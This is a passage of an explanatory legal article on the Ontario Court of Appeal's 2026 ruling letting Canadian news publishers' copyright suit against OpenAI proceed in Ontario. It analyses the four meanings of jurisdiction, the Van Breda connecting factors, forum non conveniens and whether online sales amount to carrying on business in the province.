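# The Ontario Court of Appeal's OpenAI ruling and lawsuits against foreign AI developers in Canadian courts

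## The lawsuit, the courts and four meanings of jurisdiction

On 13 November 2026 the Court of Appeal for Ontario, the province's highest court, dismissed an appeal by OpenAI, the California company that makes ChatGPT. The case is *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI, Inc.*, 2026 ONCA 814. A group of Canada's largest news publishers is suing OpenAI in Ontario for copying their articles to build its AI models, and OpenAI had argued that the dispute belonged in an American court. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026), the suit is the first in Canada over the use of copyrighted content to train generative AI.

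The judges decided only that the suit may go ahead in Ontario. They did not decide whether OpenAI infringed anyone's copyright, or whether fair dealing, the defence it would most likely raise, applies. Fair dealing excuses copying for certain purposes listed in Canada's Copyright Act. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) noted in July that Canadian courts have yet to rule on how it applies to AI training.

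### The parties and the four claims

Seven companies are suing, and they belong to five news organizations. In Toronto Star Newspapers' *Statement of Claim* (2024), the document that opened the lawsuit, the publishers gave approximate minimum counts of the works they had put online since 2015:

| News organization | Companies suing | Works owned or exclusively licensed | Works under a non-exclusive licence |
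|---|---|---|---|
| Torstar (Toronto Star, Hamilton Spectator and others) | Toronto Star Newspapers, Metroland Media Group | 1,200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Postmedia (National Post and over 130 papers in all) | Postmedia Network, PNI Maritimes | 1,750,000 | 1,750,000 |
| The Globe and Mail | The Globe and Mail | 1,000,000 | 1,300,000 |
| The Canadian Press (news agency) | Canadian Press Enterprises | 3,500,000 | none |
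| CBC/Radio-Canada (public broadcaster) | Canadian Broadcasting Corporation | 3,200,000 | 400,000 |

The last two columns total 16.1 million works. The publishers claim copyright infringement only for the 10.65 million that they own or exclusively license. For the other 5.45 million, which they publish with a third party's permission, they have to rely on the claims that do not depend on owning the copyright.

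The defendants are ten OpenAI entities, all registered in Delaware, with head offices in California. As the publishers described the structure in 2024, OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit formed in 2015, directly or indirectly owned or controlled the other nine. These were OpenAI GP, OpenAI LLC, OpenAI Global, OpenAI OpCo, OAI Corporation, OpenAI Holdings and three entities connected with the OpenAI Startup Fund. The publishers allege that all ten ran a common enterprise and should be jointly liable for everything alleged, but they concede that only OpenAI knows exactly which entity did what. This matters on a jurisdiction motion because a court generally has to find a link to Ontario for each defendant separately.

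The publishers make four claims:

- OpenAI infringed their copyright by reproducing their articles, whole or in substantial part, without permission.
- It circumvented technological protection measures, the digital locks that the Copyright Act protects, among which the publishers count paywalls, account requirements and robots.txt files (instructions that tell crawlers which pages to leave alone).
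- It broke the terms of use on their websites, which generally allow only personal, non-commercial use.
- It unjustly enriched itself, meaning that it gained at the publishers' expense with no legal reason to keep the gain.

The publishers want damages and a share of OpenAI's profits or, if they choose before judgment, statutory damages of $20,000 per work. For 10.65 million works, that comes to $213 billion, although the publishers ask in the alternative for whatever amount the court considers just. They also want punitive damages and a permanent injunction against further copying. *The OpenAI Copyright Lawsuit*, a post by Ismine Osman (2025) on the University of Calgary's law blog, cites an early article by Geist, who called the claims weak and suspected that the publishers' real goal was a settlement. OpenAI said in its first public response, reported in CTV News' *Canadian news publishers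 suing ChatGPT developer OpenAI*, that it gives news outlets "easy ways to opt-out".

### From a web page to an answer

The copying at issue happens in stages that can take place in different locations, so the parties first argued about where it happened.

In scraping, a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, requests a page from the publisher's server much as a reader's browser would and copies the text. The operator tracks page addresses so that the crawler doesn't copy the same page repeatedly. In the Toronto Star Newspapers claim, the publishers allege that OpenAI took their articles from their own sites, from the sites of partners that republish them, and perhaps from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected since 2008. OpenAI has disclosed little about its methods. For its o3 and o4-mini models, it listed publicly available internet text and material from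 partners, users and human trainers as sources of training data. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, scored the company 0 on disclosure of how it acquires data.

The copied text is then stored in a dataset. The publishers allege that OpenAI keeps records of what its datasets contain. If so, once the two sides exchange documents, it should be possible to determine which articles OpenAI copied.

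In the next step, training, software cuts the text into tokens, short pieces of words that it represents as numbers. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, its numerical parameters, to make the correct token slightly more probable. This produces a set of weights, not a folder of articles. As Osman explains, OpenAI may therefore argue that its models only extract statistical patterns, and copyright protects the expression in a work, not the facts or ideas behind it. The publishers reply that OpenAI copied the expression itself. Both claims could be true, because even if a model held only patterns, OpenAI would still have made full copies to train it.

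Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, supplements a model that has already been trained. When a user asks a question, the system fetches current web pages or stored documents and gives the model their text along with the question. The publishers allege that OpenAI keeps copying their articles for this purpose, and the copyright blogger Hugh Stephens notes in *No Surprise* that the allegation extends to articles behind paywalls. OpenAI trains a model before releasing it, but retrieval can happen when somebody in Ontario types a question, a difference that may matter later.

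The output comes last. It is the text on the user's screen, and it may summarize, quote or repeat parts of an article. Osman reads the publishers as alleging that ChatGPT's answers may reproduce their work. But the paragraph Osman cites concerns copying in response to prompts, and the publishers focus the infringement section of their claim on copies made for the training and retrieval datasets. Outputs could still become important evidence of what a model retains.

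A newspaper might have its newsroom in Toronto and its web server somewhere else, while the crawler and the training computers run in the United States and the reader is in Ottawa. OpenAI says it has no location in Ontario, does no business there, and did its crawling and training outside the province, according to Anja Karadeglija's Canadian Press article *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025).

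The public cannot fully check the evidence on jurisdiction because OpenAI obtained a partial sealing order. The sealed material includes its corporate charts, the technical details of its crawling and the locations of its training systems. Canadian Lawyer's *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI Inc* reports that journalists from the Toronto Star and the CBC opposed the order, while their employers, who are plaintiffs, did not oppose it outright. Designated representatives of the publishers may see the sealed material. The order covers only the jurisdiction motion, so OpenAI would have to justify any later sealing separately.

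### Which court does what

Canada has two sets of courts that can hear a copyright case, and they meet only at the top.

The publishers chose the provincial courts and filed in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, on the Toronto list for complex commercial disputes. A superior court has inherent jurisdiction, meaning it can hear any kind of civil dispute unless a statute or an arbitration agreement takes that power away. The losing party can appeal to the Court of Appeal for Ontario, whose decisions bind the province's trial judges. Courts in other provinces may find its reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

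The other set is federal. The Federal Court has only the powers that Parliament gives it by statute, and its decisions can be appealed to the Federal Court of Appeal. It can hear copyright infringement claims, but normally not a free-standing contract dispute between private parties, so a publisher that wants to sue over copyright and website terms together has a practical reason to prefer a superior court.

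The Supreme Court of Canada sits above both sets of courts and hears most civil cases only if it first grants leave to appeal. It regularly takes cases from Ontario. *Judgment on Appeal* (2025), for example, is its official notice of the decision in a dispute between Lundin Mining and an investor that came through the Ontario courts. The Supreme Court's rulings bind every court in the country. Until it rules on a point, the Ontario courts and the Federal Court can interpret the same section of the Copyright Act differently, and neither has to follow the other.

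### The case to November 2026

Justice Jessica Kimmel of the Superior Court, the motion judge, decided OpenAI's early requests for secrecy and for an end to the Ontario proceeding. She allowed the publishers' case to proceed against six of the ten defendants. Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), a note by the publishers' law firm, names the six as OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI LLC, OpenAI Holdings, OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global. The case did not continue against OpenAI GP and the three Startup Fund entities.

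| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2024 | The publishers file their claim in Toronto |
| 29 November 2024 | They announce the suit in a public statement |
| 30 July 2025 | The motion judge hears OpenAI's request for a partial sealing order, which she grants |
| 7 November 2025 | She rules that the case can proceed in Ontario against six defendants (2025 ONSC 6217) |
| 27 November 2025 | The Canadian Press reports her ruling |
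| By December 2025 | OpenAI is appealing |
| 13 November 2026 | The Court of Appeal dismisses the appeal (2026 ONCA 814) |

News reports differ on when the suit began. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued by Top Canadian News Publishers Over Copyright* (2024) reports that the publishers filed on a Thursday and issued their statement that Friday, which probably explains why some accounts give 29 November. A Canadian Press story carried by BNN Bloomberg on the day of the 2026 appeal ruling makes a bigger error, saying that the publishers launched the suit "a year ago". Someone seems to have reused the phrase from Karadeglija's November 2025 report for the agency, where it was correct. By the appeal ruling, the case was almost two years old, and the two sides had spent much of that time arguing over where it should be heard.

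### Four questions that share a name

Barry Sookman, a copyright lawyer who criticized parts of the motion judge's reasoning, distinguishes four questions that "jurisdiction" can refer to in Canadian law. The questions have different tests, and a court can answer yes to one and no to another.

Subject-matter jurisdiction is a court's power to decide a given kind of dispute. A family court, for example, cannot try a patent case, wherever the parties live. The motion judge held that the Superior Court had this power over all the publishers' claims.

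Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a given defendant. Ontario courts have this power over companies based in the province. If a foreign company objects to being sued there, the plaintiff must show a sufficient link between the dispute and Ontario. On this test, six of the ten OpenAI entities stayed in the case and four left it.

Another meaning is territorial scope, which concerns the reach of a statute rather than the power of a court. In this case, the question is whether the Copyright Act applies to acts done partly or wholly outside Canada. Parliament writes its statutes mainly for events within the country, so if every relevant copy were made on a server in Iowa, a Canadian judge with full authority over the parties might still find no breach of Canadian copyright. The motion judge did not decide this question. Sookman explains that OpenAI had not used a procedural rule that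 would have put it directly before her, and that OpenAI can still raise it later.

Finally, enforcement jurisdiction is about whether a court will make orders that take effect abroad. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. The question could arise again if the publishers win, because they are asking for an injunction against companies that have their head offices, and perhaps most of their computers, in the United States.

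These meanings are easy to mix up because their terms are similar. Canadian judgments often call personal jurisdiction "territorial jurisdiction", which sounds very like territorial scope. Judges also use versions of the phrase "real and substantial connection" for more than one of the four questions, although the things that must be connected differ each time. OpenAI also argued *forum non conveniens* in the alternative, which is not on Sookman's list. Under that rule, a court that has jurisdiction may decline to use it because a court elsewhere is clearly more appropriate. The motion judge rejected that argument too.

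The difference between personal jurisdiction and territorial scope has the largest practical consequences for anyone suing a foreign AI developer. Suppose a photographer in Hamilton sues a Nevada company that sells an image generator to customers across Ontario. An Ontario court could well find that the company does business in the province and must answer the claim there. But if the company had done all its copying in Nevada, and the court held that the Copyright Act does not cover copying abroad, the photographer would lose her copyright claim even though the court had jurisdiction over the company. Suing in another province would not help, since the same Act applies there. She would have to rely on American copyright law or on a claim that does not depend on copyright.

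Plaintiffs have already lost a case on territorial scope. On 24 November 2026, eleven days after the OpenAI appeal ruling, the Federal Court struck out four Canadian authors' class action against Meta. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court did so because the copying and training had taken place in the United States.

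## How Ontario courts decided they could hear the case

A foreign company usually accepts an Ontario court's jurisdiction by filing a defence on the merits, so OpenAI raised its objections first. It asked Justice Kimmel, the motion judge, to set the claim aside because the court had no jurisdiction over the dispute or the companies. If she disagreed, it asked her to stay or dismiss the case under *forum non conveniens*, which would have left the publishers to sue in the United States.

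Justice Kimmel rejected these arguments for six of the ten defendants. OpenAI appealed, and Justice B.W. Miller wrote the Court of Appeal's reasons for dismissing the appeal. BNN Bloomberg reported the dismissal but not the grounds. The step-by-step analysis in Sookman (2025) is Justice Kimmel's, and the Court of Appeal may not have adopted all of it. Canadian appeal courts review the order a judge made, so they can uphold it while adopting only part of the judge's reasoning, or none.

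### Power over the dispute

Justice Kimmel started from the Superior Court's inherent jurisdiction over civil disputes. The Copyright Act does not take away that jurisdiction, because the Federal Court has only concurrent jurisdiction over infringement suits.

OpenAI argued, roughly, that the Act covers only conduct with a real and substantial connection to Canada, a test that the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *SOCAN*, a case about music on the internet. Because the crawling and training took place elsewhere, OpenAI said, the publishers' complaint fell outside the Act, and an Ontario court had no power to decide a copyright claim that the Act did not cover.

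Justice Kimmel rejected the last step. She held that the Act's territorial scope was irrelevant to her court's power to hear a claim made under it. Sookman fairly points out that she did not address OpenAI's use of *SOCAN* on this point, but her distinction between a court's power to hear a claim and the claim's merits is an ordinary one. If someone sues a neighbour over a debt that never existed, the court has the power to hear the case and uses that power when it dismisses the claim.

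OpenAI's approach would also have been awkward in practice. A judge would have to work out which computers made which copies, and where, before she had any authority over the case, even though OpenAI holds most of that information. If she then dismissed the claim for lack of jurisdiction, the plaintiff could try another court, whereas a ruling that the Copyright Act does not cover the copying would decide the claim itself.

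The drawback is that two sides can spend years in court over a claim that Canadian law may turn out not to recognize. The usual remedy is a motion to strike, in which the judge assumes the pleaded facts are true and decides whether they could support a valid claim. The Federal Court ended the authors' class action against Meta this way, on the issue of territorial scope. OpenAI had not relied on a procedural rule of that kind, so Justice Kimmel could leave the issue for later.

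OpenAI made a similar argument about the claims for breach of contract and unjust enrichment. It said the Copyright Act pre-empts them, meaning that Parliament's rules on copying exclude other claims about the same copying. Justice Kimmel gave the same answer. OpenAI can still argue pre-emption, and it might eventually defeat those claims, but it had no bearing on whether she could hear them.

### The *Van Breda* test

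The other objection was that the court had no power over the defendants, all Delaware companies run from California. Canadian judges outside Quebec decide such objections mainly under *Club Resorts v. Van Breda*, a 2012 Supreme Court of Canada decision about two holiday accidents in Cuba. Morgan Van Breda was paralyzed when a metal structure collapsed on a beach, and Claude Charron drowned while scuba diving. Van Breda and Charron's family sued in Ontario. Club Resorts, a Cayman Islands company that managed both hotels, argued that Ontario courts should not hear the cases.

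Ten years earlier, the Court of Appeal for Ontario had told judges to weigh eight considerations in such disputes, including fairness to each side, and results were hard to predict. The Supreme Court replaced this approach with a short list of presumptive connecting factors. If the plaintiff establishes one of them, the court presumes it has jurisdiction unless the defendant shows why it should not. Both Cuban cases had such a factor and went ahead in Ontario. Van Breda's partner had arranged their stay through a contract made in the province, and in Charron's case Club Resorts carried on business there.

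*Van Breda* listed four factors for cases about torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence or defamation. Sookman adds a fifth that courts have recognized since. Justice Kimmel found that three of the five applied.

| Presumptive connecting factor | Justice Kimmel's finding |
|---|---|
| The defendant lives or has its legal home in the province | Not one of the factors she relied on |
| The defendant carries on business in the province | Established for some OpenAI companies |
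| The defendant committed a tort in the province | Good arguable case against some OpenAI companies |
| A contract connected with the dispute was made in the province | Good arguable case |
| Property connected with the claims is in the province | Not one of the factors she relied on |

The list does not include the plaintiff's home in the province or a loss suffered there, and neither is enough by itself. Having its newsroom in Toronto and losing revenue there would not be enough for the Toronto Star to bring OpenAI before an Ontario judge. A plaintiff also cannot combine several weak links of this kind to make a strong one. Courts can recognize new factors, but only if these resemble the existing ones.

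The plaintiff has to show a good arguable case that a factor applies, a much lower standard than the balance of probabilities used at trial. The judge generally takes the facts in the statement of claim as true unless the defendant files evidence against them, in which case the plaintiff needs enough evidence in reply to keep the point arguable. The standard is low because the motion comes before the two sides have exchanged documents, when a publisher has little way of knowing where a crawler ran or which company operated it. Justice Kimmel therefore found only that it was arguable that OpenAI infringed copyright in Ontario, and the trial judge will be free to find that it did not.

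A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the link is too weak to create a real relationship between the dispute and the province. *Van Breda* gives the examples of a contract made in Ontario that has almost nothing to do with the lawsuit, and a company whose business in Ontario is unrelated to the subject of the lawsuit. The Supreme Court expected rebuttal to be difficult when the link is a tort committed in the province, unless only a minor part of the tort took place there.

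### What *Sinclair* added

The Supreme Court returned to the test in *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo* (2025), a few months before Justice Kimmel ruled. The case arose from a water taxi accident in Venice. Duncan Sinclair had booked the taxi through his American Express Centurion card's travel service, and he sued in Ontario. The Italian companies among the defendants objected to the court's jurisdiction.

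The motion judge, Justice Ramsay, found that two contracts supported Sinclair's position. York University's *Van Breda Revisited* (2025) identifies them as the Centurion card agreement and the taxi booking, both between Sinclair and Amex Canada. Justice Ramsay held that there was a good arguable case that they were connected with the dispute, and that the Italian companies had failed to rebut the presumption. According to Bennett Jones' *The SCC Clarifies Approach to Jurisdiction Against Multiple Defendants*, his reasoning also drew on a contract between the card company and an outside service provider, also formed in Ontario.

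The Court of Appeal disagreed, and a five-judge majority of the Supreme Court, led by Justice Côté, upheld its finding that Ontario had no jurisdiction over the Italian companies. So the test can block a claim despite the low standard of proof. Sinclair had booked the trip from home, through a company with which he had a contract in Ontario, but he still could not sue the Italian companies there.

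Like the plaintiff in *Sinclair*, the publishers were suing a group of foreign companies that had played different parts in the same events. But the contracts in that case were between the plaintiff and a card company, or between the card company and somebody else. The publishers say that OpenAI itself agreed to the terms on their websites and broke them. If such a contract exists, it is much more closely connected to their dispute than the credit card agreement was to the boat accident.

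### A wrong committed in Ontario

When deciding jurisdiction, judges treat copyright infringement as a kind of tort, so Justice Kimmel had to decide whether any of the alleged infringement happened in Ontario. A tort can span several places. In *Moran v. Pyle* (1973), an electrician in Saskatchewan died while removing a light bulb that the defendant had made outside the province. The Supreme Court held that the tort took place in Saskatchewan because the manufacturer could have foreseen that its bulbs would end up there and that a defective one would cause harm there.

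This flexible approach is a less obvious fit for copyright. A copyright owner has a list of exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce a work, and infringement means doing one of those things without permission, so where the act happened matters more than where the harm occurred.

Justice Kimmel relied on the publishers' allegations that OpenAI had crawled and scraped websites on servers in Ontario or elsewhere in Canada, sent the text out of the province, used it to build and run its GPT models, and offered products based on those models to people and businesses in Canada. Following *SOCAN*, she considered that Canadian copyright law could apply to a transmission sent from or received in Canada. On that basis, the publishers had a good arguable case that some of the OpenAI companies had infringed copyright in Ontario.

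Sookman objects that this sequence includes acts outside Ontario and even outside Canada. The objection has some force because the *Van Breda* factor requires a tort in the province. If OpenAI copied an article from a server in Montreal onto a computer in Texas, no part of the copying seems to have taken place in Ontario. The publishers' best example is a crawler that took articles from a server in Ontario. Even then, the copy may have first existed on a machine in the United States, and Sookman cites federal decisions in which only the location of the new copy mattered.

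Justice Kimmel did not mention those decisions, but they were federal rulings and did not bind her. Where courts disagree about the law, a plaintiff who relies on one side has at least an arguable case, so her conclusion on this factor looks safer than some of her reasoning. It would be much less safe if a judge had to decide the legal point outright, as on a motion to strike.

### A contract made in Ontario

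The contract factor depends on the publishers' terms of use. Justice Kimmel held that there was a good arguable case that these terms bound OpenAI and that it broke them by scraping the sites and using the content commercially. She relied on a British Columbia decision that enforced a website's terms against a company that had scraped it. Sookman criticizes her for not analyzing whether a crawler can agree to terms, which is a difficult question of contract law.

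The factor also requires that the contract was made in Ontario. In Canada, a contract is generally made where the person who made the offer receives the acceptance. If a website's terms are an offer and a visitor accepts them by using the site, the publisher is the one who receives the acceptance. For a publisher that runs its site from Toronto, this points to Ontario, even if the visitor is a program running in another country. The rule makes the factor easier for website owners to meet, provided that a contract exists.

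The defendant does not have to have signed the contract. In *Lapointe Rosenstein v. Cassels Brock* (2016), the Supreme Court found jurisdiction over Quebec lawyers based on agreements between a car maker and its dealers. The lawyers had advised on the agreements but were not parties to them, and the Court found jurisdiction because their conduct brought them within the relationship that the agreements created. A plaintiff could use the same reasoning against a data broker that scraped a site for an AI developer, though after *Sinclair* the connection would need to be close.

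The contract factor gives the publishers a fallback. It does not depend on where copying takes place under the Copyright Act, so it could support jurisdiction even if a court rejected everything that Justice Kimmel took from *SOCAN*. One established factor is enough to raise the presumption against a defendant. Once a court has jurisdiction over a defendant on a set of facts, *Van Breda* requires it to take the whole case that arises from those facts, so a plaintiff does not have to sue for a tort in one province and for unjust enrichment in another.

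### OpenAI's rebuttal

Karadeglija reported that OpenAI's basic position was that neither the company nor its conduct was in Ontario. A defendant can use this kind of argument at either step of the test. At the first step, the defendant denies that any connecting factor exists. At the second, it argues that any connection to Ontario was too minor a part of the events for it to expect a lawsuit there.

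Justice Kimmel held that OpenAI had not rebutted the presumption raised by any of the three factors. Sookman writes that this finding, too, rested heavily on *SOCAN*, so one disputed reading of copyright law supported both steps of Justice Kimmel's analysis. If she was wrong to give weight to where a transmission starts and ends, she may have overestimated both the case for a tort in Ontario and the strength of the dispute's link to the province.

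That criticism applies less to the other two factors. The website terms are central to one of the publishers' claims, so it is hard for OpenAI to argue that they have little to do with the lawsuit. The business factor is also closely tied to the dispute, because the publishers say OpenAI used their articles to build the product it offers in Ontario. Sookman's objection to that factor is more basic. He argues that activity carried out entirely online does not amount to carrying on business in a province.

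### Why six companies stayed and four left

The ruling was only a partial win for the publishers, who lost OpenAI GP and the three Startup Fund companies as defendants. Richards Buell Sutton, a Vancouver law firm, describes the action as stayed against them, while Sookman writes that the court dismissed the claims. The effect is much the same for now. Either way, the court did not decide whether the four did anything wrong, and neither outcome would prevent the publishers from suing them in an American court.

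According to Lenczner Slaght, the publishers' lawyers, the rule that a court tests its jurisdiction over each defendant separately may have exceptions where one company acted as another's agent or where the plaintiff alleges fraud or conspiracy. In the earlier *Sinclair* case, according to Bennett Jones, all three Court of Appeal judges agreed that Ontario had no jurisdiction over the Italian companies, but they split on whether a plaintiff must establish a connecting factor and a real and substantial connection for every defendant.

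The publishers' allegation of a common enterprise was evidently not enough to tie every company in the group to Ontario. The three factors Justice Kimmel found all concern what particular companies do, such as running a crawler, developing models, selling a service or visiting a website on certain terms. A start-up investment fund may share a parent with the company that sells ChatGPT but do none of these things.

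Other plaintiffs can learn from this when they decide whom to sue. If the Nevada image-generator company belonged to a group of five, the Hamilton photographer would want to find out which of the five runs the crawler, which trains the model, which appears in the user agreement that Ontario customers accept, and which takes their money. Terms of service, privacy policies, trademark registrations and invoices often show this, and all are available before a lawsuit starts. A holding company that appears in none of these documents is a doubtful defendant unless she can plead, with some facts, that it directed the others.

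It made sense for the publishers to sue all ten companies and accept that some might drop out, because only OpenAI knew which company did what. If they had left one out and documents later showed that it did the copying, the time limit for suing it might have run out. That can be worse than having to pay part of the legal fees of the companies that drop out, as the losing side of a motion in Ontario usually does. The six that remain include OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI, Inc., which the publishers placed at the top of the group, so losing the other four probably does little harm to their case.

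Lenczner Slaght, which acts for the winning publishers, presents the ruling as a precedent that foreign technology companies offering services in Canada can face lawsuits there, even over conduct on the internet. Such lawsuits are not automatically allowed, however. The publishers had to connect each company they sued to Ontario, and they failed to do so for four of them.

### The argument for an American court

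OpenAI's alternative argument was *forum non conveniens*. A defendant seeking a stay on this ground must identify another court and prove that it is clearly more appropriate. The standard is "clearly" because, under *Van Breda*, a court that has jurisdiction normally hears the case. If two courts are about equally suitable, the plaintiff's choice stands.

The judge compares the two courts on practical grounds. *Van Breda* mentions the location of the parties and witnesses, the cost of moving the case, the effect on related lawsuits, the risk of conflicting judgments, and the difficulty of enforcing a judgment abroad. Other decisions add the law that governs the claim and any advantage the plaintiff would lose by suing elsewhere. Judges have no fixed formula for weighing these factors, and the most important one may differ from case to case.

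Courts do sometimes stay lawsuits, including those about the internet. In *Haaretz.com v. Goldhar* (2018), a Toronto businessman who owned an Israeli football club sued an Israeli newspaper in Ontario over an article about how he ran the club. Perhaps 200 to 300 people in Canada had read it online. The Supreme Court accepted that Ontario had jurisdiction because readers had downloaded the article there, but stayed the lawsuit because Israel was clearly the more appropriate place. The article dealt with events in Israel, and most of the likely witnesses lived there.

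OpenAI could compare its case to that one. The engineers who could explain its crawling and training presumably work mostly in the United States. If the publishers win an injunction or large damages, they may have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. News publishers are also suing OpenAI in American courts over similar conduct, so judges in the two countries could hear evidence about the same datasets and reach different conclusions.

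But the publishers' case had strong links to Canada. The publishers work there, as do the people who can give evidence about who owns the articles, how the companies license them and what the copying cost. Documents about training are digital, so OpenAI can send them to lawyers in Toronto as easily as to lawyers in San Francisco. The claim is for infringement of Canadian copyright. In an American court, either the judge would have to apply a Canadian statute or the publishers would have to sue under American law instead, where they would face the broader defence of fair use. Conflicting judgments are also less likely than they seem, because a ruling on American copyright does not decide whether anyone infringed Canadian copyright.

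Justice Kimmel held that the United States was not the clearly more appropriate forum. Richards Buell Sutton report that she discussed several factors, and they highlight her view that it is fairer and more efficient to let Canadian authors sue at home, as long as the foreign company they are suing properly falls under the court's jurisdiction.

That observation would help almost any Canadian writer, artist or publisher who gets past the *Van Breda* test. On its own, it is too broad a reason to refuse a stay, since a foreign defendant in a copyright case would then have hardly any chance of getting one, and Goldhar's lawsuit was stayed even though he lived in Toronto. It is more convincing together with the governing law, because a Canadian statute created the rights that the publishers want to enforce, whereas the events behind Goldhar's complaint took place almost entirely in Israel.

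The refusal of a stay was also the hardest part of the ruling to overturn, because granting a stay is discretionary. Under *Van Breda*, an appeal court should defer to the motion judge on that decision unless she made an error of law or a clear and serious error about the facts. Appeal judges owe her no deference on pure questions of law, such as what counts as a connecting factor, so OpenAI had more room to attack her findings on jurisdiction. The Court of Appeal could still uphold her order on jurisdiction if just one of the three connecting factors was sound for each of the six companies.

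## Whether online business counts as business in Ontario

Justice Kimmel found three connecting factors, and carrying on business in Ontario matters most to AI developers with no Canadian office. That factor depends on a developer's general activity in the province rather than on what it did with a particular plaintiff's work or website, as the other two do. So if selling chatbot subscriptions online is enough, most large developers already meet it.

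### What OpenAI does in Ontario

Justice Kimmel did not rely on an office or employees in the province. According to Sookman, she relied only on virtual activities. His account and the one by Lenczner Slaght together give the following list. Some of the OpenAI companies:

- ran crawlers that collected data from websites, including at least some Canadian ones
- used that content to develop their models
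- used prompts from people in Ontario to develop the models further
- offered services to people in Ontario and made contracts with customers there
- advertised to those customers
- held trademarks

Customers are better evidence of doing business in Ontario than advertising or trademarks. The Supreme Court said in *Van Breda* that advertising in a province is not enough, and a company can register a Canadian trademark before it has sold anything in the country. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes two main business lines behind ChatGPT: direct access through free or paid subscriptions, and an interface that lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. A paying subscriber in Ottawa has an agreement with an OpenAI company and uses the service at home. Since April 2024, people have been able to use the free version without an account, which leaves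 less evidence of a contract, although their prompts may still be useful to OpenAI.

The evidence about crawling was weaker. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the servers holding the publishers' works were in Ontario and Quebec. But passages of the ruling reproduced in Barry Sookman's *Copyright year in review 2025 2026* (2026) show that OpenAI said a small minority of the websites were hosted there, at least in the earlier part of the period since 2015.

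Justice Kimmel considered all these activities together. According to Lenczner Slaght, she called internet-based businesses "ubiquitous" and held that such a business can operate in Ontario if its activities, in the context of the whole business, have a sufficient connection to the province. This approach helped the publishers because crawling, prompts and subscriptions are all part of making and selling the same product. She needed to find only a good arguable case, as Carters' *Jurisdictional Ruling Opens Door for Canadian Copyright Claims Against AI Companies* (2026) notes.

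The Court of Appeal could have upheld her order on another factor, so dismissing the appeal does not by itself show that it accepted her view of online business. If Justice Miller adopted that view as a ground for the decision, it binds Ontario's trial judges; otherwise it remains one trial judge's opinion. A plaintiff suing a developer on this basis would therefore need to cite what Justice Miller wrote about the factor, not just the result.

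### Google in British Columbia

Justice Kimmel relied mainly on *Equustek v. Jack*. Equustek, a small technology company near Vancouver, accused its former distributors of using its trade secrets to make a competing product and selling it online. The distributors ignored court orders and left the province, so Equustek asked the court to make Google remove their websites from its search results. Google argued that British Columbia courts had no power over it because it had no servers, offices or staff there.

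The trial-level judge, Justice Fenlon, rejected that argument in 2014. She found that Google tailored what it showed people to their queries, locations and past searches, so its search pages were unlike a passive website that people merely read. Google also sold advertising to businesses in British Columbia, including the distributors. She accepted that her reasoning might expose Google to lawsuits in every country, but thought this was a natural result of doing business worldwide.

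British Columbia's Court of Appeal agreed in 2015 and added a point that is more useful against AI developers. It held that Google was also doing business in the province when its crawler, Googlebot, gathered data that was stored there or belonged to people there. On this view, a company can do business in a place by collecting its raw material there, as well as by selling to residents.

OpenAI resembles Google on both counts, and its relationship with customers may be closer because it sells subscriptions directly to people who use ChatGPT. Most people who use Google's search engine pay nothing, and the company earns its money from advertisers. If Google did business in British Columbia, OpenAI seems to do business in Ontario.

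But *Equustek* is a weaker precedent than its history suggests. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order against Google in 2017, but by then Google was challenging only the order's worldwide reach and no longer disputed that it carried on business in British Columbia. The Court therefore recorded the finding on jurisdiction without having to decide whether it was right. The lower courts also applied a British Columbia statute on jurisdiction, which Ontario does not have, and their rulings do not bind Ontario judges.

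### The argument for physical presence

Sookman objects that the Supreme Court requires a physical presence, and that Justice Kimmel did not mention two decisions that confirm this, *Chevron v. Yaiguaje* (2015) and *H.M.B. Holdings v. Antigua and Barbuda* (2021).

The idea comes from *Van Breda*. Justice LeBel, writing for the Supreme Court, worried that a loose definition of carrying on business would let courts everywhere claim jurisdiction over whole industries. He wrote that a company does not do business in a province merely because people there can open its website. Carrying on business, in his view, required "some form of actual, not only virtual, presence", such as an office or regular visits. Club Resorts met this standard because its representatives regularly travelled to Ontario and it had the benefit of an office there.

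In *Chevron*, Ecuadorian villagers had won a judgment of about US$9.5 billion over oil pollution and wanted to enforce it in Ontario against Chevron and its subsidiary Chevron Canada. The subsidiary had an office in Mississauga, Ontario, where the villagers had served their claim. The Supreme Court held that this gave Ontario courts jurisdiction over the subsidiary. It said the test requires a direct or indirect presence in the province and business activity that lasts for some time. It called physical premises a compelling sign of such a presence and quoted Justice LeBel's sentence with approval.

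*H.M.B. Holdings* arose when Antigua expropriated a beach resort. The Privy Council in London, Antigua's highest court, awarded the owner compensation, and the owner obtained a judgment in British Columbia to enforce the award. It then tried to register the British Columbia judgment in Ontario, where the statute made registration depend on whether Antigua had been carrying on business in British Columbia. Antigua had contracts with firms there that promoted its program for selling citizenship to investors. The Supreme Court upheld the finding that these contracts did not amount to carrying on business in the province, and again treated a merely virtual presence as insufficient.

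Sookman is right about the wording, since the Supreme Court has endorsed the requirement of an actual presence three times, most recently in 2021. A trial judge who departs from it should explain why. The decisions do not quite require a company to have an office, because *Van Breda* also mentions regular visits and *Chevron* allows for an indirect presence. OpenAI could still say that a subscription sold from San Francisco is neither a regular visit nor an indirect presence.

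### The case for counting online sales

The best reply comes from the same paragraph of *Van Breda*. After requiring an actual presence, Justice LeBel added that nobody had asked the Court to decide whether, and when, "e-trade" in a province would amount to a presence there. He said that websites and advertisements were not enough, but left open whether selling things online to people in the province would be.

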